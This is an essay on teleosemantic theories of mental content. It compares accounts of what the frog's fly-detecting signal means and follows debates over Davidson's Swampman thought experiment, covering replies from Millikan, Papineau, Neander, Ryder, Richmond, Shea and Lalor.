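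The same method works inside one animal, with the monkey's visual system as producer and the system that controls its movements as consumer. Papineau thinks it also stops a regress. If a sentence has meaning because someone interprets it, and interpreting it means having a further thought, something must give that thought its meaning too. On this account, the consumer interprets a signal by acting on it, so the explanation does not need another meaningful state.

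Even a new signal can have content. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is. The direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and its duration to the distance. A dance may combine a direction and a duration that have never occurred together before, but it still has content, because earlier bees found nectar when dances corresponded to the nectar's location according to a general rule, and the new dance falls under that rule. Millikan holds that the content of a signal is whatever the rule pairs it with.

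Critics object that evolution rewards success, whether or not the animal's beliefs are true. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream it believes has water in it. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. It satisfies its thirst only by luck, because its belief did not do what such beliefs are for, which is to fit behavior to where the water is. Inflated beliefs about one's own popularity are a harder case. Suppose these beliefs persist because they keep people enterprising, and they do this by being false. Papineau answers that such a belief also has a second function, which is to guide action. Someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize will not win it if the belief is false. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a way to decide which function fixes content. Papineau chooses the function of guiding action towards whatever the person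 currently wants.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that any of this amounts to truth. They accept that evolution can give a state the function of guiding responses to things in the world, but think a state can have this function without representing things as being a certain way. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory involves more than a useful correlation between signals and the world. The consumer's function determines what a signal is supposed to correspond to, so a signal is correct if it corresponds to that and incorrect if it doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether truth involves anything more, but Millikan's theory at least allows for error, which the simple causal theory did not.

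### Four accounts of the frog

According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Millikan and Papineau launched this approach, now called teleosemantics, in the mid-1980s. Its defenders agree that content depends on functions but disagree about which functions matter, and the frog has become their standard test case.

For Millikan, the consumer of the frog's signal is the mechanism that catches prey. In earlier frogs, this mechanism helped the frog survive by feeding it, which it could do only when there was food where the tongue went. So the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. It is true if the target is any edible insect, even one that isn't a fly, and false if the target is a pellet.

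Papineau also starts from the consumer but concludes that the frog's signal means "flying insect". Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, then to nutrients in the blood and eventually to offspring, so the signal might seem to mean "stomach filler" or even "reproduction enhancer". To rule out these later effects, Papineau borrows Karen Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have within the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump, although pumping also helps to deliver oxygen. If oxygen does not arrive, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but cannot swallow it, the catching system has still performed its specific function. In 2003 Papineau thought the frog's signal had no single content, but he changed his mind because of Neander's idea.

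His answer has a weak spot. He says the system is for catching insects, not small dark specks, because catching a speck of dirt brings no advantage. But an insect is better than a speck only because of what happens after the catch, and he leaves those later effects out of the content.

For people and some other animals, which have desires, Papineau uses the aims of those desires to determine when a belief is true. If I want food and a belief sends me to the fridge, the belief's truth condition is whatever ensures I get what I want, namely that there is food in the fridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the truth of a single belief doesn't ensure this. I must also be right about where the fridge is, and gravity must keep working, though I may have no belief about gravity.

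Dretske combined function with his earlier notion of indication, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In 1986 he tested this on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Oxygen kills these bacteria, and the magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, since the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field.

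Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby causes, such as magnetic fields or patterns of light, that its inner state could represent instead. In Stich's outline of the theory, conditioning connects an inner state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and this gives the state the function of indicating it. A frog's fly detector is inborn, so on the 1986 theory its signal has no definite content. The learning requirement seems too strict, because it would deny definite content to any inborn perceptual system. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement, but he still thought learning necessary for the kind of content that explains behavior.

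In Neander's theory, by contrast, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Selection can favor only sensitivities that earlier animals had. Frogs' eyes responded to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. Light reflected from the object also causes the signal, but Neander excludes it because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

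On Neander's account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything; it was just unlucky that the small dark thing was not food. Frogs can still make errors, as when some with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Neander defends her account on the grounds that it fits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect surface features before deeper properties. Papineau thinks she wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal's systems fail.

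| Theory | What settles the content | The frog's signal means | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the consumer needed in order to succeed | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | What the consumer needs for its specific function | Flying insect | Yes |
| Dretske (1986) | What learning gave the state the function of indicating | Nothing definite, as the detector is inborn | No definite answer |
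| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

Fodor thought this variety showed a flaw in the whole approach. The disputed idea, as he puts it in *Against Darwinism*, is that the frog's snap is aimed at flies because selection favored it for catching and eating flies. But suppose that, where frogs evolved, every fly was a small, dark moving thing and every small, dark moving thing was a fly. In 1990 he argued that selection for snapping at flies would then equally have been selection for snapping at small, dark moving things. If it is up to us which description to use, evolution has not settled which content the signal has.

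A natural reply is that two properties can always occur together without both explaining an animal's success. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues that biologists who study how animals find food rely on this difference, because a state counts as the solution to a problem only under some descriptions. For example, a frog that needs energy solves its problem by catching food, not by catching dark things. Millikan makes the same point with her example of a red coat.

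But this does not answer the objection, because an animal's success usually has several explanations. Neander gives the example of antelopes in which selection favored an altered form of hemoglobin. The altered form helped them take up more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. All these effects helped it spread. Similarly, the frog's tongue shot out because of a dark moving shape, and this benefited the frog because it caught food. Both the shape and the food are part of the history of selection, even if some dark specks were never flies.

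Each of the main theories can meet this difficulty by choosing a link in the chain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have ample resources to do so. But Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the evolution of frogs and still disagree about what the signal means. So selection fixes the content only when combined with a reason for looking to the signal's consumer or to its producer.

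Paul Pietroski tried to show that a state's content is not fixed by its consumer, the part of the creature that uses the state. He imagined creatures called kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things produce and that makes them approach those things. These kimu climb hills each morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf. The state spread only because it led kimu away from predators, so according to Millikan's theory it means something like "no snorf here" and does not represent red at all. Yet the kimu would rush toward a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf, and a living kimu might not even recognize a snorf.

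Millikan accepts the result. Papineau suspects that readers picture the kimu with eyes like ours, which guide many kinds of behavior. If their visual state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, then "red" might well be the condition all this behavior needed. If the state only moves them away from danger, it is less strange to say that it is about danger. This reply weakens the example considerably, but it also means that the content of a perceptual state depends on how many uses an animal has for it.

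Consumer-based theories also face the opposite worry, that they put too much into the content. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so perhaps the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system would then need the function of producing signals that match this detailed condition, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information. She too therefore gives the producer a role in limiting content.

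Others look for a compromise or accept the indeterminacy. Nicholas Agar proposes that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez favors something close to "fly", since being a fly explains why the visible features and the food occur together. Daniel Dennett sees no problem if the frog's signal has no single correct content. Karl Bergman compares the signal to a vague word and argues that human beliefs need not be indeterminate in the same way. Still, according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the indeterminacy problem was a leading reason philosophers came to think the whole program might fail. The problem is less damaging if content can be somewhat indefinite in a frog and more definite in animals that use the same information for many purposes.

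### No relevant past, no content

These theories differ on which content the frog's signal has, but on the selected-effect definition of function, they all imply that it has content only because of its past. A state with no relevant past has no function and so no content, however well it guides behavior now.

The required history can belong to an individual's ancestors rather than to the individual. The first time a fly passes a young frog, the frog's signal already has content because of what happened to its ancestors. An individual can also have a purpose it is unable to fulfil. Millikan says that catching females is a purpose even of a blind male hoverfly. In both respects, this requirement differs from requiring each thinker to have had contact with what it thinks about.

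Millikan asks readers to imagine that a cosmic accident has just assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of them beside them. What looks like the double's heart pumps blood, but Millikan denies that pumping is its function. She also denies that its eyes have the function of helping it find its way about, or that its scratching has a function when it scratches an itch. On her theory of content, its brain states are therefore neither true nor false. Her 1984 book contained a case of this kind, two years before Davidson's Swampman.

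## 1986: Davidson's Swampman

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the accidental double its best-known form on March 28, 1986, in an address to the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles. The address, "Knowing One's Own Mind", appeared in print in 1987 and again in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). In the story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It walks out of the swamp, greets his friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, Davidson's theory of how one could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language.

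Davidson insists that there is a difference. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't remember Davidson's house or know anyone's name. He doesn't mean "house" by the sound "house", because he never learned it in a setting that could give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson also says he doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

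This verdict applies to Swampman when he has just formed. In a footnote, Davidson says that an object made by accident or by design could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. In the same footnote, he credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example.

### The argument about self-knowledge

Swampman takes up only a few lines of Davidson's paper about how people know their own minds. I usually know what I believe without looking for evidence, but I have to work out what you believe from what you say and do. Twin Earth seemed to undermine this self-knowledge. If Oscar's belief is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, and neither knows any chemistry, then perhaps neither knows what he believes. Davidson accepted that facts outside a person help determine what that person's beliefs are about. He also thought it obvious that people generally know what they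 think, so he had to show that the two claims are compatible.

Davidson blamed the apparent conflict on two assumptions. One is that a thought identified by its relation to something outside the head is not wholly in the head. The other is that people can't have special knowledge of a thought that isn't wholly in the head. He argued against the first by comparing a belief to a sunburn, which is on the skin even though only the sun can cause one. A lamp might leave someone else's skin in exactly the same condition, but that person would not be sunburned. He thought Swampman showed more directly than Twin Earth that two people can be physically identical and differ in what they think.

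Davidson himself raises an objection to this comparison. A doctor who may examine only the skin can't tell whether the sun burned it, and if we can examine only our own minds, we seem no better able to tell what our thoughts are about. Davidson replies that having a thought doesn't consist in inspecting an object in the mind. A word gets its meaning from whatever the speaker regularly applies it to. So although she can be wrong about what is in front of her, she can't be wrong most of the time about what she means. Her listeners have no such guarantee and must work out her meaning from evidence.

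Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, finds the comparison unconvincing because thoughts, unlike skin, are about things. He also argues that three claims can't all be true: that Davidson and Swampman have matching brains, that they have different minds, and that mental events are brain events. But he treats the third claim as interchangeable with a stronger one, that the brain's present state fixes the mind. Only the stronger claim rules out different minds in matching brains, because two brain events can match in every internal detail and still have different causes, just as the two burns do.

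More importantly, I think Davidson needs more than the sunburn comparison to show that Swampman has no thoughts at all. Skin burned by a lamp is not sunburned, but it is still burned. Similarly, Swampman would lack Davidson's thoughts but might have others.

### Learning, not ancestry

His reason concerns how words become connected to things. If someone accepts a sentence when she sees the moon, and only then, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon." People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson holds that all thought and language must rest on some direct encounters of this kind, because otherwise nobody could find out what anyone else means. He adds that this argument requires no science fiction, so his theory would survive even if Swampman were a bad example. The argument may establish what a sentence means when the speaker has a history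 of using it, but it doesn't show that a speaker with no history means nothing.

In *Externalisms*, the opening paper of a 1996 symposium on his work, Davidson adds that the first examples a learner is given settle what a word applies to for that learner, even if the teacher has mistaken a fake cow for a real one. He also thinks that a creature can think only if it and another creature respond to the same object and notice each other's responses, because their occasional disagreements make the idea of a mistake possible. The creature also needs language.

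These requirements have nothing to do with natural selection. On Papineau's account, a vervet monkey's eagle call is true or false because of how such calls helped earlier monkeys. Davidson mentions such calls but does not count them as signs of thought. He takes the same view of an African bird that leads people to beehives and shares the honey, since nothing suggests that the bird has any idea that a belief could be false. Despite its long evolutionary history, the bird lacks what Davidson thinks Swampman could acquire by living among people.

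Millikan's accidental double of 1984, by contrast, had no thoughts because it had no evolutionary history. Millikan writes in *On Swampkinds* that Davidson cared mainly about Swampman's missing personal history, while she cared mainly about his missing ancestry. A newly made Swampman lacks both, so the two philosophers agree about him at first, but after a few months they would disagree. By then Swampman would have met Davidson's friends and used the word "house" for real houses, which might satisfy Davidson. But Millikan thinks reference requires both the right ancestry and the right personal history. Swampman's brain would still contain nothing that evolved for forming concepts, so he could not use his brain correctly or incorrectly to form them.

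### From illustration to objection

Many readers thought it obvious that Swampman has thoughts and concluded, contrary to Davidson, that theories based on history must be wrong. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes Fodor's 1994 reply that Swampman thinks that it's Wednesday and that water is wet, just as Davidson does. Fodor generally gives more weight to what would cause a thought than to what did cause it. Water has never caused Swampman to think "water", but it would in situations close to his actual one.

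The objection applies with particular force to teleosemantics in its usual form, which relies on past selection:

1. A state has content only if it, or the mechanism that produces it, has a function that comes from past selection.
2. Nothing in Swampman has such a function.
3. So Swampman has no beliefs.
4. But Swampman does have beliefs.
5. So the claim in line 1 is false.

Millikan accepts the first three lines, so the dispute is about line 4. The objection threatens every theory that defines functions by their history, whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food". By 1996 Millikan, Papineau and Neander had all published replies in the journal *Mind & Language*.

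The same intuition need not count against Twin Earth. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* proposes that we interpret people by both their past use of a word and their present dispositions, and that past use usually wins when the two conflict. On his first morning on Twin Earth, Oscar is disposed to call XYZ "water", but his years of calling H₂O "water" outweigh this, so his word still refers to H₂O. Swampman has no past use to outweigh his dispositions, so his word "water" can refer to the water around him. The proposal accounts for both cases by letting history affect which content a state has without requiring every state with content to have a history.

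### What does Swampman lack?

Whether line 4 seems obvious depends partly on which of Swampman's apparent abilities we consider. Recognition and memory are the easiest to deny him. Leclerc borrows Roderick Chisholm's idea of a "rooted" property, which a thing can have at one time only if it also exists at some other time. For example, nobody can be divorced at the first moment of his existence. Recognizing a friend and remembering a house require a past in the same way, and even *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* concedes that Swampman can't recognize anything. But this shows very little about whether he thinks, because a man with a false memory of a house doesn't remember it either, and he certainly has thoughts.

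Leclerc also says that knowing what a word means depends on the past, because in one sense, to know something is to have learned it and not forgotten it. This is more doubtful, since a critic can say that Swampman got by luck the ability that everyone else gets by learning.

The answer may also vary from word to word. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* describes another hypothetical replica of Davidson, which appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He could not think about Memphis, but perhaps he could think about toasters, since being a toaster depends on what a thing is for, not what it is made of. The name "Berkeley", as he uses it, might be like "Prometheus", which refers to nobody but still lets people have thoughts of a kind.

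It is harder to deny that Swampman has beliefs, because we use beliefs to explain what people do. If Swampman punched one of Davidson's friends, it would be strange to excuse him because he had no thoughts. Leclerc, who denies that Swampman shares Davidson's beliefs and desires, admits that this makes Swampman's behavior puzzling. Speakers apply old words to new situations by judging them similar to earlier ones, and Swampman has not been in any earlier situations. His brain would still produce the right movements, since it matches Davidson's. But we couldn't say that he walks to Davidson's house because he wants to go home, and I find this the most uncomfortable consequence of Davidson's verdict.

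Davidson's verdict is about meaning and thought, and he does not say that Swampman feels nothing. Leclerc takes Swampman to be conscious and to have sensations. So one can hold that Swampman feels pain when he stubs his toe but has no beliefs about the toe. Some philosophers can't accept this combination, because they think that pain itself represents damage to the body.

People outside philosophy disagree about the case too. Language Log's *Retraction Watch* (2023), a blog post about a comic strip that jokingly accused Davidson of plagiarizing the comic-book monster Swamp Thing, drew conflicting comments. One reader thought that Swampman clearly knows the friends' names and remembers the house, although many of his memories are false. Another compared him to dice that happen to land on someone's phone number, which would not amount to knowledge. A third took Davidson to be denying that Swampman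 is conscious. These readers chose to comment and were not all answering the same question, so we can't infer from their comments how common each view is. A useful survey would have separate questions about recognition, meaning, belief and pain.

### Doubts about the case

Some critics doubt that the story makes sense. Read and Allesøe (2019) argue in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* that people would soon notice a difference between Swampman and Davidson. Swampman appears in a different part of the swamp, but his brain registers the position, posture and view that Davidson had, so Read and Allesøe expect him to be deeply confused and perhaps permanently insane. They also argue that a being who comes into existence in an instant has no present, because experience takes time and an instant has no duration.

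One might reply that Swampman would be no worse off than a man who is knocked unconscious and wakes up a few yards away. Read and Allesøe answer that Swampman would be more deeply confused, since he would never have moved from one place to the other. They allow that the story would work if he appeared exactly where Davidson had been and had Davidson's past, but then he would simply be Davidson. It seems, though, that we can put the replica in Davidson's exact position without giving him Davidson's past, which the case is meant to remove. Physicists also normally include the motion of particles in a system's state at an instant, so a replica could match Davidson's motion too. Read and Allesøe dispute this, but even if Swampman needed a few seconds to come to his senses, we could ask about his thoughts after that.

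Millikan also raises a more lighthearted doubt about whether Swampman could form at all. Biologists told her that molecules such as hemoglobin can't form just because the right ingredients collide. Physics seems to allow another route, in which a decomposed body reassembles itself as every process in the swamp runs backward. But then Swampman would run backward too, with light streaming out of his eyes and his meals turning back into hamburgers. These problems are about making a living body, so they don't arise for a chance-made copy of a language model, because a file of numbers has no metabolism and no sense of where it is.

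Another difficulty comes from Davidson's own philosophy. According to Read and Allesøe, Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out in 2005 that a radical interpreter needs to know only which sentences a speaker accepts and what in the surroundings prompts him to accept them. So an interpreter who met Swampman would conclude that he recognizes his friends. Lepore and Ludwig thought Davidson's philosophy would be more consistent without Swampman. Davidson apparently came to regret inventing Swampman but kept the requirement behind the story. In a 2001 remark that Leclerc quotes, he still says that people must have encountered some of the things they talk about in order to refer to them.

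Even if Swampman is possible, the disagreement about him might be only about words. Millikan recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel. The man had circled the tree the squirrel was on, but the squirrel had kept moving so that its belly always faced him. He had gone around it in one sense but not in another, and there was nothing left to discover. An ordinary thinker has an evolutionary past, a personal past, a certain inner structure and certain ways of responding to the world. These normally come together, so we may never have had to decide whether the word "thought" applies when some of them are missing. Millikan believes the disagreement is about more than a word, but she says anyone who argues about Swampman has to show why.

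## 1996 to 2025: answers to the Swampman objection

In their 1996 replies, Millikan, Papineau and Neander had to explain why it isn't absurd to deny that Swampman has thoughts when he forms. Later philosophers looked for theories on which he has thoughts within minutes of forming, or immediately.

### A kind held together by history

Millikan starts from the way scientists generalize. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs are alike for a reason. Their genes are copies of earlier genes, and selection weeds out harmful changes. Millikan calls a group a real kind when its members are alike for a good reason. Gold is also a real kind, but its samples are alike because they share an inner structure. Human beings share no such structure. Almost every human gene comes in more than one version, and Millikan denies that the genes most people share are what make them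 human.

Swampman and Davidson belong to one real kind because their internal structure matches, so someone could discover by studying Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. Davidson and you also belong to one real kind, the human species. But Millikan argues that no real kind includes both you and Swampman, except *physical object*. If chance could produce swamp people, it could also produce everything between a swamp person and the Eiffel Tower, and no natural boundary would separate the swamp people from the rest. She thinks beliefs and thoughts form kinds the way humans do, so on her view Swampman's states are not beliefs or thoughts.

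This affects more than his thoughts. Swampman is neither tall nor short, quick nor slow, because these words compare someone with a biological group and he has none. If a cannibal could make good soup from his brain, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

Millikan accepts that people can infer things about Swampman from facts about humans. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too. But she says this inference works only by logic, because the story stipulates that Swampman matches Davidson, and nothing in the world makes him resemble humans in general.

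Millikan's argument requires minds to be more like frogs than like gold, since a lump of gold that lightning made by chance would still be gold. The philosopher Nicholas Shea objects that she has not ruled out a second kind, defined by present organization, that would serve the same explanations. We could predict what Swampman will do as well as we can predict what Davidson will do, which suggests that there is such a kind. Millikan partly answers this objection in her paper. She believes that if psychologists defined thinking by what a system does, whatever it is made of, they could deduce things from their definition but could not discover anything more. That seems too pessimistic, because systems with the same organization might have a great deal in common, and only research could show how much.

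### Belief and water

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau defends teleosemantics by comparing belief with water. He treats the theory as a scientific discovery, not as an account of what people mean by "belief". People could recognize water before they knew that it was H₂O, and they recognize beliefs by their typical causes and effects. According to teleosemantics, the states that play this role turn out to have selected-effect functions. Papineau thinks that imagining Swampman no more refutes this theory than imagining a lake of XYZ, a different liquid that looks and behaves like water, refutes chemistry.

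At first Papineau took this to mean that a good theory could overrule people's intuitions about the case. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. He answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that cows are conscious too, and most people accept killing them because cows don't make plans or pursue projects. Without contentful states, swamp people couldn't do these things either.

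David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar problem about a brain implant. A surgeon means to replace a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon device, but mistakenly uses an exact copy that formed by chance in the laboratory overnight. If the copy does everything the lost part did, it would be absurd for the patient to complain about its history.

Papineau now replies that people care about the role a state plays, not what fills it. A traveler dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink XYZ, but this is no evidence against the theory that water on Earth is H₂O. Likewise, if swamp people existed, it would be wrong to eat them, because something in them would play the role of beliefs and plans, even though only selected states play that role in our world.

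This reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau admits that if there were plenty of real swamp people, teleosemantics would be false. Critics have therefore looked for real cases. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, offers a similar argument without fictitious creatures. One way to do this is to describe organisms with traits too new for selection to have favored them. But Richmond (2025) observes in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* that a defender can usually point to some older selected mechanism behind a new trait.

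Papineau's reply also leaves open whether Swampman has beliefs. He has none if the word "belief" applies only to the kind of state that plays the role in our world, but he does have them if it applies to whatever plays the role. Papineau regards this as a question about English usage. His reply therefore defends the claim that our own beliefs are selected states, but it doesn't show that every possible state with content needs a history.

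Peter Schulte argued in 2020 that the analogy between belief and water fails. Being H₂O makes something water because it explains how water behaves. Water also covers 71 percent of the Earth, but nobody would say that this makes it water. The brain's present structure, which Swampman shares, explains what a belief does now, while past selection does not.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that a historical relation, rather than an inner property, can unite a kind. If Millikan is right about frogs, such kinds exist. But Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. This is a large concession, because Schulte objects that history doesn't explain how representation works today.

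### Could anything be wrong with Swampman?

Karen Neander's 1996 paper compared Swampman with an accidental cow. According to Millikan, Neander objected that biologists define species by descent and that philosophers should not change that definition. If biologists are right, the accidental cow is not a cow, whether or not it gives milk.

A related argument says that being healthy or defective also depends on descent. Brendan Lalor illustrates it in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. Suppose that a clot blocks one of his coronary arteries, and at that moment an exact double forms by chance. Both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with Lalor, because his heart is not doing what hearts were selected to do. But nothing was ever selected to make the double's heart pump, so on this view there is nothing wrong with the double. The same reasoning applies to thought:

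1. A state has content only if some standard determines whether it is correct.
2. Only a history can set such a standard for a body or brain.
3. Swampman has no history.
4. So Swampman's states have no content.

Neander adds that learning can't give Swampman real beliefs. Even the parts of his visual system that respond to edges have no function, so what looks like learning is only "replica-learning", which produces replica-beliefs.

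Most people would probably say something is wrong with a creature that is clutching its chest and about to die. Louise Antony, who also wrote about Swampman in *Mind & Language* in 1996, made a similar point about medicine. As Richmond develops it, an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. Doctors can judge an organ by whether it keeps the patient alive. Neander could answer that this standard comes from the doctors' interests, not the heart, but whether the double survives doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

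Papineau also rejects line 2, although he shares Neander's general approach. Any theory that gives states truth conditions also gives a standard for calling them correct, whether or not it mentions history. So the argument succeeds only if theories that don't mention history fail to give states truth conditions.

To make the argument more persuasive, Fred Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. He denied that the needle on the copy's gas gauge represents how much gas is in the tank. This seems right for a gauge nobody has looked at. But a gauge is useful only to a driver, while Swampman's brain guides his own movements, so the car is a weak basis for deciding what we should say about him.

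### Why Swampman finds the door

If Swampman has no beliefs, we can't explain his walk to Davidson's front door by what he believes and wants. But his arrival is hard to treat as a coincidence, since he would also have found the door if he had started from the other end of the street.

Richmond turns this difficulty into a thought experiment. Someone cleans Swampman up and sends him to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without telling either laboratory which man it has. Both record brain activity, run memory tests and build models of how their subject finds his way. Richmond sees no way in which the models of Swampman would be worse. If scientists can explain navigation just as well without the history, their explanations did not depend on it. And if representation is whatever it must be to serve such explanations, we shouldn't define it by history.

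The thought experiment is meant to reveal what matters in explanations of ordinary people. It doesn't assume that Swampman has beliefs just because scientists would use beliefs to explain what he does. As Richmond says, people also model traffic as a fluid, though it isn't one. Biologists have similarly learned what makes frogs and toads attack by showing them cardboard dummies, and nobody objects that the dummies aren't prey. Richmond uses this comparison to answer Daniel Dennett and others who dismissed Swampman as too ridiculous to bear on science.

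Millikan could reply that the scientists who studied Swampman were lucky, because they relied on what is known about humans and had no good reason to expect him to be like a human. This seems true, but it concerns what the scientists were entitled to expect and doesn't identify anything missing from their explanation of how he found the door.

Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman* tries to explain Swampman's success without crediting him with true beliefs. Ryder compares the brain to a machine that makes a mold of any object put into it and produces a small plastic model. If a hat goes in, the model represents that hat, because the machine's function is to copy the shape of whatever goes in. On his theory, regular patterns in the world shape the cortex in a similar way. Something in Swampman's brain matches Davidson's house, but the house did not shape it. Swampman can still use it to find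 his way around the house, just as a hiker could use a rock that happened to match the house, even though the rock wouldn't represent the house.

Ryder still thinks Swampman has beliefs and desires. The structure in Swampman's head sometimes adjusts to sensory input, as a belief does, and sometimes steers him toward what he needs, as a desire does. But these beliefs are neither true nor false. We can say that he opened the door because he expected to see his mother, as long as we remember that we chose this content for convenience.

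Ryder makes a good case that a belief can be neither true nor false, strange as that sounds. In his example, a "Swampwoman" looks like Ruth Millikan but has a jumbled brain that fits the world badly. It would be odd to credit her with many false beliefs about Millikan's cats. But if someone jumbled Millikan's own brain in the same way, we might well say that she now had false beliefs about her cats. History seems to matter most when the brain fits the world poorly. When the fit is good, the fit explains how Swampman gets through the door, and history explains only why Davidson's brain came to fit the house.

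### Shea's compromise

In Shea's theory, published in 2018, the role of content is to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Correctly representing the position of food helps explain why a rat gets it, and misrepresenting the position explains why the rat fails. Shea argues that a newly formed Swampman has no content because he has no successes or failures for content to explain.

To make this precise, Shea defines a task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

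- The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it has in the past helped such systems to evolve, led this system to learn the behavior, or helped this organism to survive.

An inner state then has content if its relation to something in the world, such as a correlation, helps explain how the system performs its task.

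Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that runs along a track. Suppose its charging point is 10 meters from one end. A register *r* tracks the robot's distance from that end, another, *t*, holds 10, and the motor responds to the difference *d* = *t* − *r*. At 4 meters *d* is 6, so the robot drives forward. At 13 meters *d* is −3, so it backs up. It reaches the charging point wherever it starts, and recharging there has kept it running. If a fault makes *r* read 7 when the robot is at 4 meters, the robot will stop short of the charging point, and we can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresented its position.

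Now suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws together an identical robot, and another accident changes *t* from 10 to 7 before the robot has moved. The robot will reliably stop at 7 meters. We could say that it fails to reach its goal or that it succeeds in reaching a new one, and nothing about the robot favors either description. If the robot had already been recharging at 10 meters, the change would be a fault.

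Shea admits that this relies on intuition, and that someone could instead define success as whatever a system reliably brings about. He also includes history because, in nature, reliable outcomes usually occur together with a past that explains why the system produces them and an inner mechanism that explains how. He thinks this is why explanations in terms of correct representation work so well.

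On this account Swampman acquires content gradually. At first he has all of Davidson's dispositions but no task functions, so if he reaches for a branch and catches it, he hasn't yet got anything right. Shea illustrates this with two monkeys created by chance, one of which reaches for grapes while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first neither is making a mistake. But the first monkey's disposition soon gets it food and is reinforced by learning, while the other's does not. By the end of his first minute, Swampman has kept himself alive by breathing and may have steadied himself on the branch a few times. The states that guide his hand can then begin to be right or wrong about where the branch is. Shea does not say how many catches this takes, though he allows that a single episode is sometimes enough for learning.

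By the end of the first day, Swampman has found water, eaten and slept in Davidson's house. The states that guide him to the kitchen now have content, and if he turns the wrong way in the dark, he has misrepresented where it is. Abilities he hasn't used still have no functions. After a year, people have paid, praised and corrected him, and all of this counts as learning, just as a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. On Millikan's theory he would still have no thoughts, which Shea finds much harder to accept than a lack of content at the first moment.

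A creature formed by chance may never acquire some functions. In some species of spider, the female eats the male when they mate. The male's approach doesn't help him survive, and he can't learn from it, so its function comes from the offspring it gave his ancestors. A male spider formed by chance would approach in the same way and die before the approach had any function. Shea's theory also sets aside conscious beliefs and states that depend on language. It can explain how Swampman comes to represent the position of a branch, but not whether he ever believes that it is Wednesday.

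Evolution is only one of the histories Shea accepts, so Landau and Keren (2026) suggest in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not rule out its having content.

Richmond objects that Shea's compromise is unstable, because we can always send Swampman to the laboratory a little earlier, before he has learned anything, and the scientists will explain his abilities just as well. They would still want to know how he gets from one place to another more often than by chance, whether or not anyone calls this success. Richmond seems right that Swampman's behavior needs explaining from the start. But at that point the scientists could not say whether he had made an error, just as they could explain why the robot stops at 7 meters without being able to say whether stopping there was an error.

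### Content from a single act

Lalor had proposed an even faster route in 1998. Suppose a fly is bothering him and he is about to wave it away when his double forms in the swamp. The double's hand starts to move too. The double will soon stop if there is no fly in the swamp, but if there is one, he will keep waving, follow it with his eyes and mutter about it. Lalor holds that by then the states controlling the double's hand are about the fly, because feedback from the fly has helped keep them going. Within a few eye movements, other states come to represent the edges of a nearby tree. So Lalor rejects Neander's charge that this is only replica-learning.

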